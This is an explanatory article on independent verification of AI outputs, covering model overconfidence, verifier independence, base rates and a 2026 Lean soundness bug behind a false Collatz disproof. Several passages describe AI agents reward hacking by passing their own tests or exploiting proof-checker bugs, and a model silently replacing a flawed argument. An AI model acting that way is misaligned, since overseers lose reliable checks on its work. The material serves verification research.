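# Independent verifiers for the outputs and claims of AI systems

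## What an independent verifier is

An independent verifier decides whether to accept an AI system's output, and is separate from the system that produced it, called the *generator*. The output may be a factual answer, a mathematical proof, a computer program or a proposed action. The *verifier* compares it with a *specification*, a precise statement of what the output must satisfy. For a program that sorts numbers, the specification might require it to return the numbers it received, in ascending order. If the specification required only ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list would pass. In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) distinguish what people want from what they wrote down, and note that checking a program against the written specification cannot by itself close the gap between the two.

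Some verifiers are ordinary software, such as a test suite that runs a program on chosen inputs, or a proof checker whose small trusted core, the kernel, inspects every step of a proof. Others are AI systems, such as a model trained to grade proofs or a language model that checks another model's factual claims. A verifier can also be a model of the world that predicts what a proposed action would do before anyone carries it out.

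### Why a generator's own assurance is weak evidence

The easiest check is to ask the generator whether it is right. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) asked flagship models from six AI laboratories questions about a synthetic archive of financial documents, and had them give a confidence score from 0 to 100 with each answer. On the questions that needed the longest chains of look-ups, with the relevant documents buried among irrelevant ones, the models were right between 38% and 71% of the time. Sánchez reports that they stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong, so a reader could not have used the scores to pick out the errors.

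Models seem to be overconfident in their answers partly because the answers are presented as their own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested six openly downloadable models by showing them multiple-choice questions with a candidate answer, presented either as the model's own or as the user's. All six gave the same answer higher confidence when it was presented as their own, by an average of about 16 to 27 points out of 100, depending on how the researchers asked. Because the answer was identical, the extra confidence carried no information about whether it was right.

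A model's stated confidence does carry some information about whether its answer is correct. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.94 between stated confidence and the chance of being correct for five reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and 0.48 for the other models. But a high correlation only shows that confidence rises and falls with accuracy, and a model can be overconfident throughout and still have one. The models in that study still tended to be overconfident on some tasks, including logical reasoning.

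A generator can also test its own output. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, studied ten AI agents that carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. The agents almost always tested their first complete solution, and the researchers then ran that solution through the official grader. When an agent's check reported a fault, the solution was wrong 93% of the time, but when the check passed a solution, it was right only 52% of the time. The checks caught only 61% of the wrong solutions.

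Sion and April give several reasons to expect this from an agent that writes both a program and its tests. If the agent keeps working until the tests pass, it may satisfy them without doing the intended task (*reward hacking*). If it has misread the specification, the program and the tests share the misreading, so the tests don't reveal it. Even an agent that understood the specification perfectly will test only what it thought of. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) compares the arrangement to "marking one's own homework".

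Some evidence suggests that models are also simply more lenient toward their own answers. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged answers to questions about medical images, including wrong answers from themselves and from other models. After the analysis adjusted for how readily each model accepts answers in general and how plausible its mistakes are, the odds of a model accepting a wrong answer were still 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the answer was its own.

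### Four senses of independence

A separate checker can differ from the generator in its code, training, evidence or incentives, and it may differ in only some of these. For example, a second copy of the generator, started in a fresh session with access to the original documents, has different evidence but the same training. A rival company's model has different training, but if it reads only the generator's summary of those documents, it has no new evidence.

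A checker with different code runs on its own logic. Examples include proof checkers and fuzzers, which feed a program unexpected inputs and check for crashes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* says these tools judge against something other than the model's expectation. Having a different author gives less protection than one might expect. Sion and April cite a well-known software engineering experiment by Knight and Leveson in which independently developed programs failed in correlated ways.

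Different training means that the checker is another AI model, usually from another developer. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, warns that the two models may still share training data and make the same errors more often than chance would predict. Song planted 150 errors in 30 code samples, tutorials and presentation scripts and asked models to find them. One review by the model that produced the work plus one by an outside model found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by the producing model found 42.7%. But the mixed pair did not significantly beat two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. In Sion and April's own study, a verifier from another provider did not improve detection.

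Different evidence did help in that study. Sion and April seeded 46 faults in three small software services. A verifier that worked from the specification in a fresh context, without the builder's conversation or tests, detected more of the faults than the builder's own tests did, though it occasionally wrote a test that expected the wrong result. *VeriHarness* (2026) explains how a model can usefully check the work of another copy with identical parameters. Several attempts at the same task expose disagreements, and the verifier can then look up or recompute the disputed point. However, a fresh session doesn't always help much. In Song's data, it raised a combined score for finding errors and avoiding false alarms from 27.1% to 28.6%, which is not a significant difference.

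Standards for critical software have long asked for verifiers who are financially independent of the developers. Sion and April apply this to AI agents by requiring that the verifier's objective not depend on the builder's success, because a verifier rewarded when a release goes through has the same incentive as the builder. They would also bar the verifier from fixing the faults it finds, since doing so would make it a second builder.

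A verifier's independence is a matter of degree. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) proposes a scale for auditors of AI agents. At the bottom, the auditor and agent share a model version, prompts, tools and hosting. At the top, they share no learned components, and the auditor gets its data through a separate channel. The scale grades evidence separately, and an agent's own account of what it did ranks lowest.

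### Why checking can cost less than producing

A checker that had to redo all of the generator's work would often be too expensive to bother with. For many problems it doesn't have to. Suppose a host is choosing guests from among Ana, Ben, Cleo and Dev, and the guest list must obey six rules:

1. Ana comes, or Ben comes, or Cleo comes.
2. Ana stays away, or Ben stays away, or Cleo comes.
3. Ana stays away, or Ben comes, or Dev comes.
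4. Ana comes, or Ben stays away, or Dev comes.
5. Ana comes, or Cleo stays away, or Dev stays away.
6. Ana stays away, or Cleo stays away, or Dev stays away.

Somebody proposes inviting just Ben and Dev. One glance at each rule settles it: Ben's presence satisfies rule 1, Ana's absence rules 2 and 3, Dev's presence rule 4, and Cleo's absence rules 5 and 6. Finding a list without help means searching through the 16 possible ones, of which four work. That is still easy, but with 60 friends there are 2⁶⁰ possible lists, more than a billion billion, while the work of checking a proposal grows only with the number of rules. The check also comes out the same whether the proposal came from a careful search or from an AI that nobody trusts. (The opposite claim, that *no* list obeys the rules, is harder to check. Nobody knows a short check for it that works in general.)

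The puzzle is a small case of 3-SAT, a standard computer science problem in the class NP. A computer can check a proposed solution to any NP problem quickly, meaning in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. P is the class of problems that a computer can also solve quickly. Most people expect that solving is sometimes much harder than checking, which would mean P does not equal NP, but nobody has proved it. Lance Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that if P equaled NP, one could in theory efficiently find a proof of any theorem whose formal proof is not too long.

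The Exponential Time Hypothesis was a stronger conjecture about the gap between finding a solution and checking one. It held that there is some constant c greater than zero such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs about 2ᶜⁿ steps, where n is the number of variables (friends, in the puzzle). OpenAI refuted it in October 2026. Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the new algorithm's exponent grows roughly as n·log log n/√(log n), which for large enough n falls below cn however small c is. The algorithm is still far too slow to put 3-SAT in P, and it gives nothing new for some other NP problems, such as the Traveling Salesman problem, where the best known methods still take roughly 2ⁿ steps. Fortnow also expects that it will never beat the 3-SAT solvers already used in practice. In everyday computing, checking a solution is still easier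 than finding one, but no one has proved that this holds in general.

Verifying is also not easier than generating for every kind of output. *The Future of Facts* (2026), which studies the gap between the two in language models, mentions earlier work documenting models that are better at generating than at verifying. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) requires that a verifier's acceptances track the truth, that it cost far less to run than the generator, and that a generator trained against it cannot systematically earn reward for false claims. According to the paper, such verifiers exist today only where the rules are formal, as in proof checking, running programs and games, and every substitute, including human raters, fails the last requirement under enough optimization pressure.

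*Scalable oversight* refers to methods that let a weaker overseer supervise a more capable system. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem as a weak verifier checking the outputs of more powerful AI systems. One prominent proposal is debate, in which two AIs argue for different answers before a weak judge.

### Errors, guarantees and base rates

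A checker makes a *false acceptance* when it accepts a wrong output and a *false rejection* when it rejects a right one. Its false-acceptance rate is the share of wrong outputs it accepts, and its false-rejection rate is the share of right outputs it rejects.

Theorists ask for more than low error rates. A checker has *soundness* if it never accepts a false claim, and *completeness* if it accepts every true claim that comes with proper support. Both definitions may allow exceptions with a stated small probability. A measured rate describes how the checker did on one batch of outputs, whereas soundness, as Guan and colleagues define it for proof systems, has to hold against a cheating *prover*, the powerful and untrusted party that tries to convince the verifier. The difference matters when a generator can try again. If a checker accepts 10% of wrong answers and its mistakes are independent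 across attempts, a generator that submits 22 wrong answers has about a 90% chance of getting at least one accepted.

Even without any cheating, the error rates alone don't tell a user how far to trust an acceptance. Take a checker that accepts 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, and give it two batches of 100 answers:

| | 70 of 100 answers right | 5 of 100 answers right |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 66.5 | 4.75 |
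| Wrong answers accepted | 3 | 9.5 |
| Share of accepted answers that are right | about 96% | about 33% |

The checker is the same in both columns, but the second batch contains so many wrong answers that the 10% it falsely accepts outnumber all the right ones. For an acceptance to be as trustworthy there as in the first batch, the false-acceptance rate would have to fall from 10% to about 0.2%. A checker's value therefore depends on the proportion of right answers it is given. This is a problem because people most want a checker for hard problems, where most of a generator's answers may be wrong.

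Luo and colleagues' measurements show this effect. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, caught 70% of its own wrong solutions, while the much stronger GPT-5.5 caught only 50% of its own. Yet the solutions that passed Qwen's check were right 30% of the time, against 64% for GPT-5.5, because only 12% of Qwen's first solutions were right, compared with 49% of GPT-5.5's.

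## Proof-checking software: the false Collatz disproof that Lean accepted

Mathematicians use programs called *proof assistants*, which check every step of a proof that a person or an AI system has written in a formal language. These programs are designed for a false-acceptance rate of zero. The most popular among mathematicians is Lean, which the computer scientist Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013 while at Microsoft. Its shared library, Mathlib, contains nearly 300,000 theorems that new proofs can use (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*).

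People used to write formal proofs by hand. Hales cites the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres. Its formal proof took about 20 work-years and ran to about 500,000 lines. In September 2026 Anthropic announced an AI-written formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that took 11 days and ran to 13 million lines. Nobody is going to read 13 million lines, so confidence in such a proof depends almost entirely on the program that checks it.

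### How Lean checks a proof

Most of Lean's code helps build a proof from input written by a person or an AI. It fills in details missing from the input and runs search procedures called *tactics*. The result is a *proof term*, a complete record of the argument. The kernel then checks each step against the rules of Lean's logic. A mistake in the proof-building code should do no harm, because the kernel should reject any faulty term that results.

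Here is a complete theorem with its proof:

```
theorem one_plus_one :
    1 + 1 = 2 := rfl
```

The first line names the theorem. The second gives the statement before the `:=` and the proof after it. LambdaClass' *The hitchhiker's guide to reading Lean 4 theorems* explains that `rfl` stands for "reflexivity" and amounts to the claim that both sides compute to the same value. The kernel evaluates each side, gets 2 both times, and confirms that the results match. If the statement were 1 + 1 = 3, the kernel would get 2 and 3 and reject the proof.

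Lean's logic is a *type theory*, in which every expression has a type. The number 2, for example, has the type "natural number". A statement is also a type, and a proof of the statement is an expression of that type, so the kernel checks proofs by checking types. An expression whose parts don't fit together, such as a function on numbers applied to a word, is *ill-typed*, and the kernel must reject it. One statement, called False, is supposed to have no proof. Every statement follows from False, so if the kernel accepted a proof of False, it would also accept a proof of any other statement.

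Because Lean keeps the proof term, users can export it to a file and check it again with programs written by other people. The main external checker is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Mario Carneiro wrote another, lean4lean, in Lean itself. The hope is that a bug in one checker will be absent from the others.

How much checking a proof needs depends on where it came from. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which try to mislead the user or exploit a bug. It counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. For everyday honest work, the check marks in Lean's editor are enough. If a proof might be malicious, the guide recommends a tool called comparator, which checks that the code proves the requested statement without extra assumptions and then runs the proof through one or more kernels.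 (Lean can't establish whether that statement is the one the user meant.)

### The disproof

The Collatz conjecture is about a procedure that starts with any positive whole number. Each step halves the number if it is even, or triples it and adds one if it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually reaches 1. It is nearly a century old, and extensive searches have found no counterexample.

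On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, produced with AI assistance, that the Collatz conjecture is false. It contained no `sorry`, the word Lean users write in place of a missing proof. The Lean kernel accepted it, and so did a week-old version of nanoda.

Kumar knew the proof was bogus when he used it. According to *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a LessWrong post about a wager, he had found a bug in Lean and "cheekily" used it in launching a company. The company uses Candle, a proof checker that Kumar co-wrote and that comes with its own proof of correctness. Anyone who reviewed the Collatz proof, including Anthropic's model Claude, could find the cheat. The wager is over whether reviewers will keep catching such cheats. One side expects that within a year a false proof of this kind will survive scrutiny by both humans and AI.

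On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's proof to a small proof of False and reported it to Lean's developers. The bug didn't depend on the Collatz conjecture and could have been used to "prove" anything. The developers had a fix ready an hour after the report. *Lean 4.32.2* (Lean Language Reference, 2026), the release note for the repaired version, says the exploit worked even against comparator.

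### What the kernel failed to check

Lean users can define new types of data by listing the ways to build them. A family tree, for example, could consist of a person and a list of smaller family trees. This definition is *nested*, because the type it defines appears inside another type, the list. The kernel handles a nested definition by generating a simpler auxiliary type and working with that. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that some parts of the original definition could disappear in this step. The data never used these parts, but they could still contain an ill-typed expression, and the kernel never checked them. Such an expression could be used to prove False.

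Users were very unlikely to hit the bug by accident, because Lean's ordinary front end checks these parts of a definition and would have caught the ill-typed expression before it reached the kernel. Exploiting the bug required a program that sent the definition directly to the kernel. Some people suggested that Lean should restrict such programs, but de Moura calls the idea misguided. Users aren't supposed to have to trust the front end, and an attacker can get around it anyway, for example by writing Lean's compiled files directly. The kernel therefore has to reject bad definitions on its own.

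Nanoda did check the part that the kernel skipped, but it had an unrelated bug. When a proof picked one component out of a compound object, nanoda did not verify the name of the object's type. Jeremy Chen had reported this, and nanoda's fix came out a week before the Lean bug was reported. Kumar's proof relied on both bugs, because the part that the kernel skipped contained an expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted. An up-to-date nanoda would have rejected it.

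Two such bugs came to light within about a week of each other. De Moura reports that Kumar believes the timing was just a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda bug report. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean and reviewed the fix, suggested another explanation, that AI models had recently become strong enough to find bugs like the one in the kernel.

Carneiro's lean4lean shared the kernel's bug because its code for this kind of definition was ported from the official kernel and lacked the same check. Carneiro is also working on a proof that lean4lean implements Lean's logic correctly, but the proof did not yet cover these definitions. De Moura says that finishing it would have exposed the bug. Running lean4lean as well as the official kernel therefore added almost no assurance about such definitions, even though the two programs have different authors.

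### Whether a second checker helps

Two days after Gopinathan's report, Lawrence Paulson, who first developed the rival proof assistant Isabelle, questioned the whole practice of rechecking. He writes in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026) that he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. Nanoda had just missed one too. Storing complete proofs for other programs to recheck also takes a lot of memory, and Paulson compares rechecking to towing a spare car everywhere in case of a breakdown, then finding that the spare doesn't work either.

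Paulson favours a design that goes back to the computer scientist Robin Milner. Peano Lab's *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* explains that the software has a protected data type called "theorem". Other code can obtain a theorem only by calling one of a few trusted functions, each of which applies a rule of logic. A tactic can combine these functions in any way but cannot forge a theorem, so the system doesn't need to store the proof. The drawback is that an outside program has nothing to recheck unless somebody sets the system up to record its steps.

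In a postmortem published on 1 August, De Moura answers the argument about nanoda without mentioning Paulson. The false proof got through only because two implementations had different bugs and one of them was out of date. De Moura concludes that checking with an independent kernel still works if users keep both programs current. Lean's developers have since made nanoda run by default in the online version of comparator, and they track its updates daily.

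The postmortem also contains better evidence against Paulson's claim than the Collatz case. After the bug became public, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI helped Lean's developers search the kernel with an AI specialised in cybersecurity. They found further programming mistakes, which took six fixes, and nanoda caught all of them. So an independent checker can catch errors that the kernel lets through. Paulson could fairly reply that people found these bugs by looking for them, and that nanoda has still not saved anybody from believing a false theorem. But it had few opportunities. Breitner recalls in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that people found very few soundness bugs in Lean for many years before 2026.

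How much a second checker helps also depends on whether the errors in a proof are accidental or deliberate. If two checkers each accept one in a thousand accidentally flawed proofs, and their mistakes are unrelated, only about one such proof in a million would get past both. But someone trying to fool both checkers needs only one exploitable bug in each and a way to combine the two in a single proof, which is what Kumar had. Each additional checker makes an attack harder because the attacker must find another bug, but it helps much less than multiplying the error rates would suggest, especially now that AI has made bugs easier to find.

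An AI agent under pressure to deliver a proof could look for a bug in the checker instead, a form of reward hacking. This risk is mostly hypothetical so far. Breitner writes that he has not yet seen an agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless explicitly asked to.

Paulson also argues that Lean's kernel does too much. In set theory, or in the simpler type theory that Isabelle mostly uses, the developers assume a few principles and derive everything else from them, including the kinds of definition that caused the trouble in Lean. Paulson calls this "honest toil", a phrase he borrows from Bertrand Russell. It is laborious, but a mistake in a derivation outside the kernel cannot produce a contradiction. He acknowledges that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, and recommends HOL Light and HOL4, which have had fewer, to people whose main concern is soundness. He calls Candle, a verified version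 of HOL Light, "the ultimate" choice.

This seems to deserve more weight than the spare-car comparison, because the kernel's programmers can't forget a check that it doesn't have to perform. Lean's developers have moved some way towards it by simplifying the logic that checkers must implement. In August Breitner also released a tool that rebuilds Lean's data definitions from a few basic types and proves that the rebuilt versions follow the right rules, which is the kind of work Paulson had in mind. Breitner nevertheless thinks that people exaggerated the danger of nested definitions. He thinks the theory behind them was always plausible, and that the risk was in the fiddly bookkeeping needed to implement it.

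### Checkers with proofs of their own

Adding checkers and simplifying the kernel both make an undetected bug less likely. Breitner wanted a checker with a proof that it would never accept a false statement. His first attempt, which he began with Claude on 30 July, was a version of nanoda that would justify each of its steps in set theory as it ran. It could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow for practical use, and he abandoned it.

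The checker that succeeded, con-leche, needs no such justification while it runs, because a single proof covers everything it could accept. Claude wrote the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision, and Lean has included con-leche since October. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) calls it the first Lean kernel written in Lean and proved consistent. On Mathlib, it executes about 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel and checks the whole library in about 100 seconds on eight threads.

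"Consistent" here means that every collection of definitions and theorems con-leche accepts has a *model* in set theory. Roughly, one can assign a set to each type so that every expression of that type corresponds to an element of the set. The statement False corresponds to the empty set. A proof of False would have to correspond to an element of that set, which has none, so con-leche cannot accept one. The result rules out programming mistakes in the checker's logic, including the kind behind the Collatz disproof. It also addresses the worry that Lean's logic might itself be contradictory.

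The proof must assume that the set theory used for the model is consistent. Hales describes an earlier result of this kind, in which Benjamin Werner translated a relative of Lean's logic into ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, plus a hierarchy of *inaccessible cardinals*. These are infinite sizes so large that ZFC, if it is consistent, cannot prove they exist. Some such assumption is unavoidable because Gödel showed that a consistent system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency.

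There is also some circularity, because the official Lean kernel checked con-leche's proof. In principle, an undiscovered kernel bug could have let a faulty proof through, but only if the proof happened to depend on that bug. The proof is ordinary Lean code, so other checkers can recheck it.

De Moura points to a more practical gap. The proof is about con-leche's source code, but a computer runs the machine code that Lean's compiler produces, with help from a supporting library called the runtime. Both the compiler and the runtime can have bugs. Ilunga (2026), in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, describes one that the security firm Trail of Bits found with the help of GPT-5.6. When compiled, one of Lean's functions for handling text gave a different result from the one its logical definition implies. The firm used the two results to derive a contradiction, and from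 it a very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem.

The proof relied on an optional feature that tells Lean to trust compiled code, not on a kernel bug. Lean records the use of this feature as an additional axiom, which a user can see by listing the theorem's assumptions. Lean's developers fixed the problem within five days, but it shows how compiled code can behave differently from a definition that people have proved things about, and con-leche is also compiled code.

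To reduce this risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust. He then used a tool called Aeneas to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows con-leche's checking algorithm. Con-ron uses a different compiler and runtime, and de Moura considers it very unlikely that both would have the same bug. The two checkers have nearly identical logic, which people normally try to avoid in a backup. But that logic has a proof, so Breitner needed only the compiler and runtime to differ.

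Users can now run a proof through all of these checkers with one command, `lake check --paranoid`. The developers also maintain the Lean Kernel Arena, which tests checkers on both valid and invalid proofs. It ranks the checkers first by how many invalid proofs they accept, then by how many valid ones they reject. Breitner counts 36 checkers there.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The new checkers soon had an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis to check. Levent Alpöge released it on 20 November 2026 as a Lean library of 17 million lines. The hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about where the zeta function equals zero. Mathematicians care about it largely because those zeros govern how the prime numbers are distributed.

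Andrew Sutherland of MIT began testing it the same day, using Claude Code to run the checks. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, had these results by that evening:

| Checker | How it relates to the official kernel | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Official kernel | | Accepted all 175,187 modules |
| lean4lean | Follows the official kernel's code closely | Accepted all modules, five of them only after Sutherland raised a limit on computing steps |
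| nanoda | Separate implementation in Rust | Accepted the full proof in about 28 minutes |
| con-leche, newest version | Separate implementation in Lean, proved consistent | Accepted the full proof in 3 minutes 15 seconds |
| con-leche and con-ron, older versions supplied with Lean 4.36.0 | con-ron is a Rust translation of con-leche | Declined to give a verdict |

The older versions declined the proof because they did not support one type it used, which was a failure of completeness. A checker that declines whatever it can't handle can still be sound, so the consistency proof gives no assurance that con-leche can check any particular valid proof.

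The acceptances are strong evidence that the proof is correct. A wrong proof would have to exploit one bug in the official kernel and another in nanoda. It would also have to pass con-leche, which would require a fault in the compiler or runtime, a mistake in the consistency proof that the official kernel failed to detect, or a contradiction in set theory. Lean4lean adds less evidence than the other checkers because so much of its design comes from the official kernel.

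The proof used Lean 4.33.1, which still had the compiled-code bug Trail of Bits had found. But the Trail of Bits trick leaves an extra axiom among a theorem's assumptions, and Sutherland's list of this theorem's assumptions contained only Lean's three standard axioms, so the proof could not have relied on that trick.

In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities declared full confidence in the proof. By then dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same export file, which checkers including con-ron had checked. The communities assessed the proof using four questions from Xena's guide to judging such claims, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026): whether the formal statement is the intended one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether the proof is valid. On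 the third question, comparator and a separate comparison mode in con-leche both confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly Mathlib's version of the Riemann hypothesis. Malicious code in the original library could not have interfered with the checkers, because they worked from the exported file, which is inert data.

As Paulson complained, the check needs considerable computing resources. The exported proof takes up about 62 gigabytes when unpacked, and Sutherland advises having about 50 gigabytes of memory to run con-leche on it. De Moura mentions a larger existing project of more than 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of over a billion, and says that the current way of running external checkers does not scale to projects of this size. His team is working on more compact export files and on checkers that can process a library in stages, so that they don't have to start over after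 every change.

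## Whether the checked statement is the intended one: OpenAI's 722 mathematics papers

A proof checker certifies that a formal statement follows from the axioms, but someone still has to decide whether that statement is the theorem people care about. This was easy for the Riemann hypothesis because Mathlib already contained the statement.

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, shows on his blog, Xena, how easily a formal statement can go wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. This line of Lean looks like the same claim:

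```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

One attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean reads: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ does not equal cⁿ. This compiles, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Requiring a, b and c to be positive fixes the statement.

Anyone who tried to prove this statement would discover the mistake, because no proof of it would compile. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous. If the repaired line also required n to be a multiple of 4, it would cover only a case that Fermat proved in the seventeenth century. A correct Lean proof of that case would pass every kernel, and only a person who read the statement would notice that most of the theorem was missing.

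### The release

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, all produced by an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that an average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. It promises Lean versions of "many of the proofs", with more to follow. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) quotes the notes that came with the files, which warned that some results without Lean versions "could have issues".

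Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others relied on. None of the three withdrawn papers had Lean code.

About 45% of the papers did have some Lean code. Buzzard counts 290 results with Lean code, and for around 38 of them, about 13%, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, which Buzzard calls an impressive achievement in itself, but it is not Lech's conjecture. A mathematician who posts as theHigherGeometer (2026) believes that the code for another prominent paper, on the homotopy hypothesis, has the same problem.

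OpenAI described the code only as accompanying the papers, and Buzzard's impression is that the company published before some of the formalisations were finished. Readers who see "checked in Lean" next to a paper's title may assume that the check covers the result the title describes. Four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) wrote in *On mass-produced math* that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. In November Buzzard wrote that many of the papers still lacked the necessary tests, though he had no reason to expect any to fail.

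### The work behind Buzzard's four questions

Buzzard's first question about any such proof is whether the formal statement is the right one. How much reading this takes depends mostly on how many of the necessary definitions are already in Mathlib, whose contributors have checked them carefully. Three examples show the range:

| Statement | Lean code a reader must check, beyond Mathlib |
|---|---|
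| The zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8 (from OpenAI's release) | 9 lines |
| The classification of finite simple groups | About 5,600 lines of definitions |
| The Hodge conjecture (a statement only, with no proof) | Possibly much of a body of over 10,000 lines |

The first statement uses Mathlib's own definition of the zeta function, so Leech and colleagues think it would be hard to rig. Mathlib lacks several of the concepts needed even to state the Hodge conjecture.

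Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. The classification theorem lists them all: some infinite families, plus 26 exceptions called the *sporadic groups*. In October 2026, Axiom announced a Lean proof of the theorem. The file with the statement imports more than 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library. The 5,600 lines that matter include definitions of the sporadic groups, most of which Mathlib doesn't have. Buzzard had not met anybody who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully. He writes that by far the strongest evidence for the statement is that Axiom's system proved it.

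The existence of a proof is evidence that the definitions are right. If the library had defined one sporadic group wrongly, the real group would probably be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and have no proof. But this reasoning catches only mistakes that make the statement false. If the definition of one family were so loose that it admitted groups that don't belong there, the theorem would become easier to prove, so somebody still has to read the 5,600 lines.

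The second question is whether the code compiles. Fermat's Last Theorem was the hard case, even though its statement fits on one line. Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof. He put the files in a sandbox, because AI-generated code could in principle delete everything on his computer, and quickly ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he could say nothing about the proof until he saw it compile, so the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The proof compiled on that machine.

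The third question is whether the code proves the statement without extra assumptions. Lean's manual explains that comparator automates most of this check once a user has written the intended statement in a trusted file. The sample configuration in comparator's documentation on Reservoir, an index of Lean packages, permits three axioms: one that makes logically equivalent statements equal, one that lets mathematicians treat related objects as the same object, and the axiom of choice. Rute (2025) wouldn't rule out a further axiom that stands in for a known result too hard to formalise, but thinks each one makes a proof "twice as hard to trust". The fourth question is whether the proof is valid, which a user can check by running a second kernel.

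Only the first question needs a mathematician's judgment, and right answers to the other three can't make up for a wrong answer to it. If somebody gave comparator a file stating Corollary 5.4 of the Lech paper, a valid proof of it would pass, but Lech's conjecture would be no better established.

Once a wrong definition is in a library, every later theorem that uses it means something other than it appears to, although all the proofs still check. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, support large-scale formalisation but worry about calls to do it as fast as possible. They think a badly done effort would at best waste resources and more likely do lasting damage.

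### The dispute over the Navier–Stokes proof

Even when the formal statement is right, a question remains about the accompanying paper. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a viscous fluid moves. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that their solutions can blow up in finite time, which means roughly that a smooth flow can stop being smooth. Hales notes that the result is for a fluid acted on by an external force. OpenAI published a paper in ordinary mathematical prose with a Lean proof, and described the Lean code as a formalisation of the paper's results.

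Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, object that the Lean proof is not a translation of the prose proof. They distinguish two tasks that people call autoformalisation. In the first, somebody has already translated the theorem's statement correctly, and the AI looks for any proof that Lean accepts, using the prose proof as a guide. In the second, the AI has to translate the whole text faithfully, including each step of the argument. An AI that succeeds at the first task may have repaired or replaced the original argument without saying so.

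They show this with a small example. The theorem is that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof, based on the factorisation p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)² and the claim that both factors are nonnegative. At x = 0 that product is −1, whereas p(0) is 1. The model used the right factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), to write a correct Lean proof. Lean accepted it, although the original argument was still wrong.

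In OpenAI's case, they describe two mismatches in detail. One concerns a lemma about a function F on a torus (a square with opposite edges joined). The lemma bounds the derivatives, up to order m, of the solution to an equation involving F. The paper's version requires bounds on the derivatives of F up to order m + 4, while the closest Lean results require m + 5. The difference comes from how the proofs count derivatives. Both split F into waves of different frequencies k. Solving the equation can enlarge a wave by a factor of about |k|, and each extra derivative of F offsets about one such factor. With four extra derivatives, the paper gets a sum of terms like 1/(1 + |k|)³, which is finite in two dimensions. The Lean proof uses one derivative to cancel the enlargement and four more to make the terms shrink like a fourth power. The Lean lemma is therefore weaker, because it assumes more about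 F.

The other mismatch occurs where the paper shows that two solutions must coincide. The paper bounds a term involving pressure using only the size of the difference between the two velocities. The Lean bound also involves how steeply that difference varies, and Bastounis and colleagues find the two bounds hard to compare. The Lean argument also avoids a theorem that the paper cites from the literature, presumably because the simpler fact it uses instead was easier to formalise.

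None of this casts doubt on the blow-up theorem. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct. They don't claim that the prose proof is wrong, only that it still needs ordinary peer review. That seems right, and it matters for anyone who wants to reuse the paper's methods. For example, a mathematician who needs the lemma with m + 4 derivatives can't cite the Lean proof for it.

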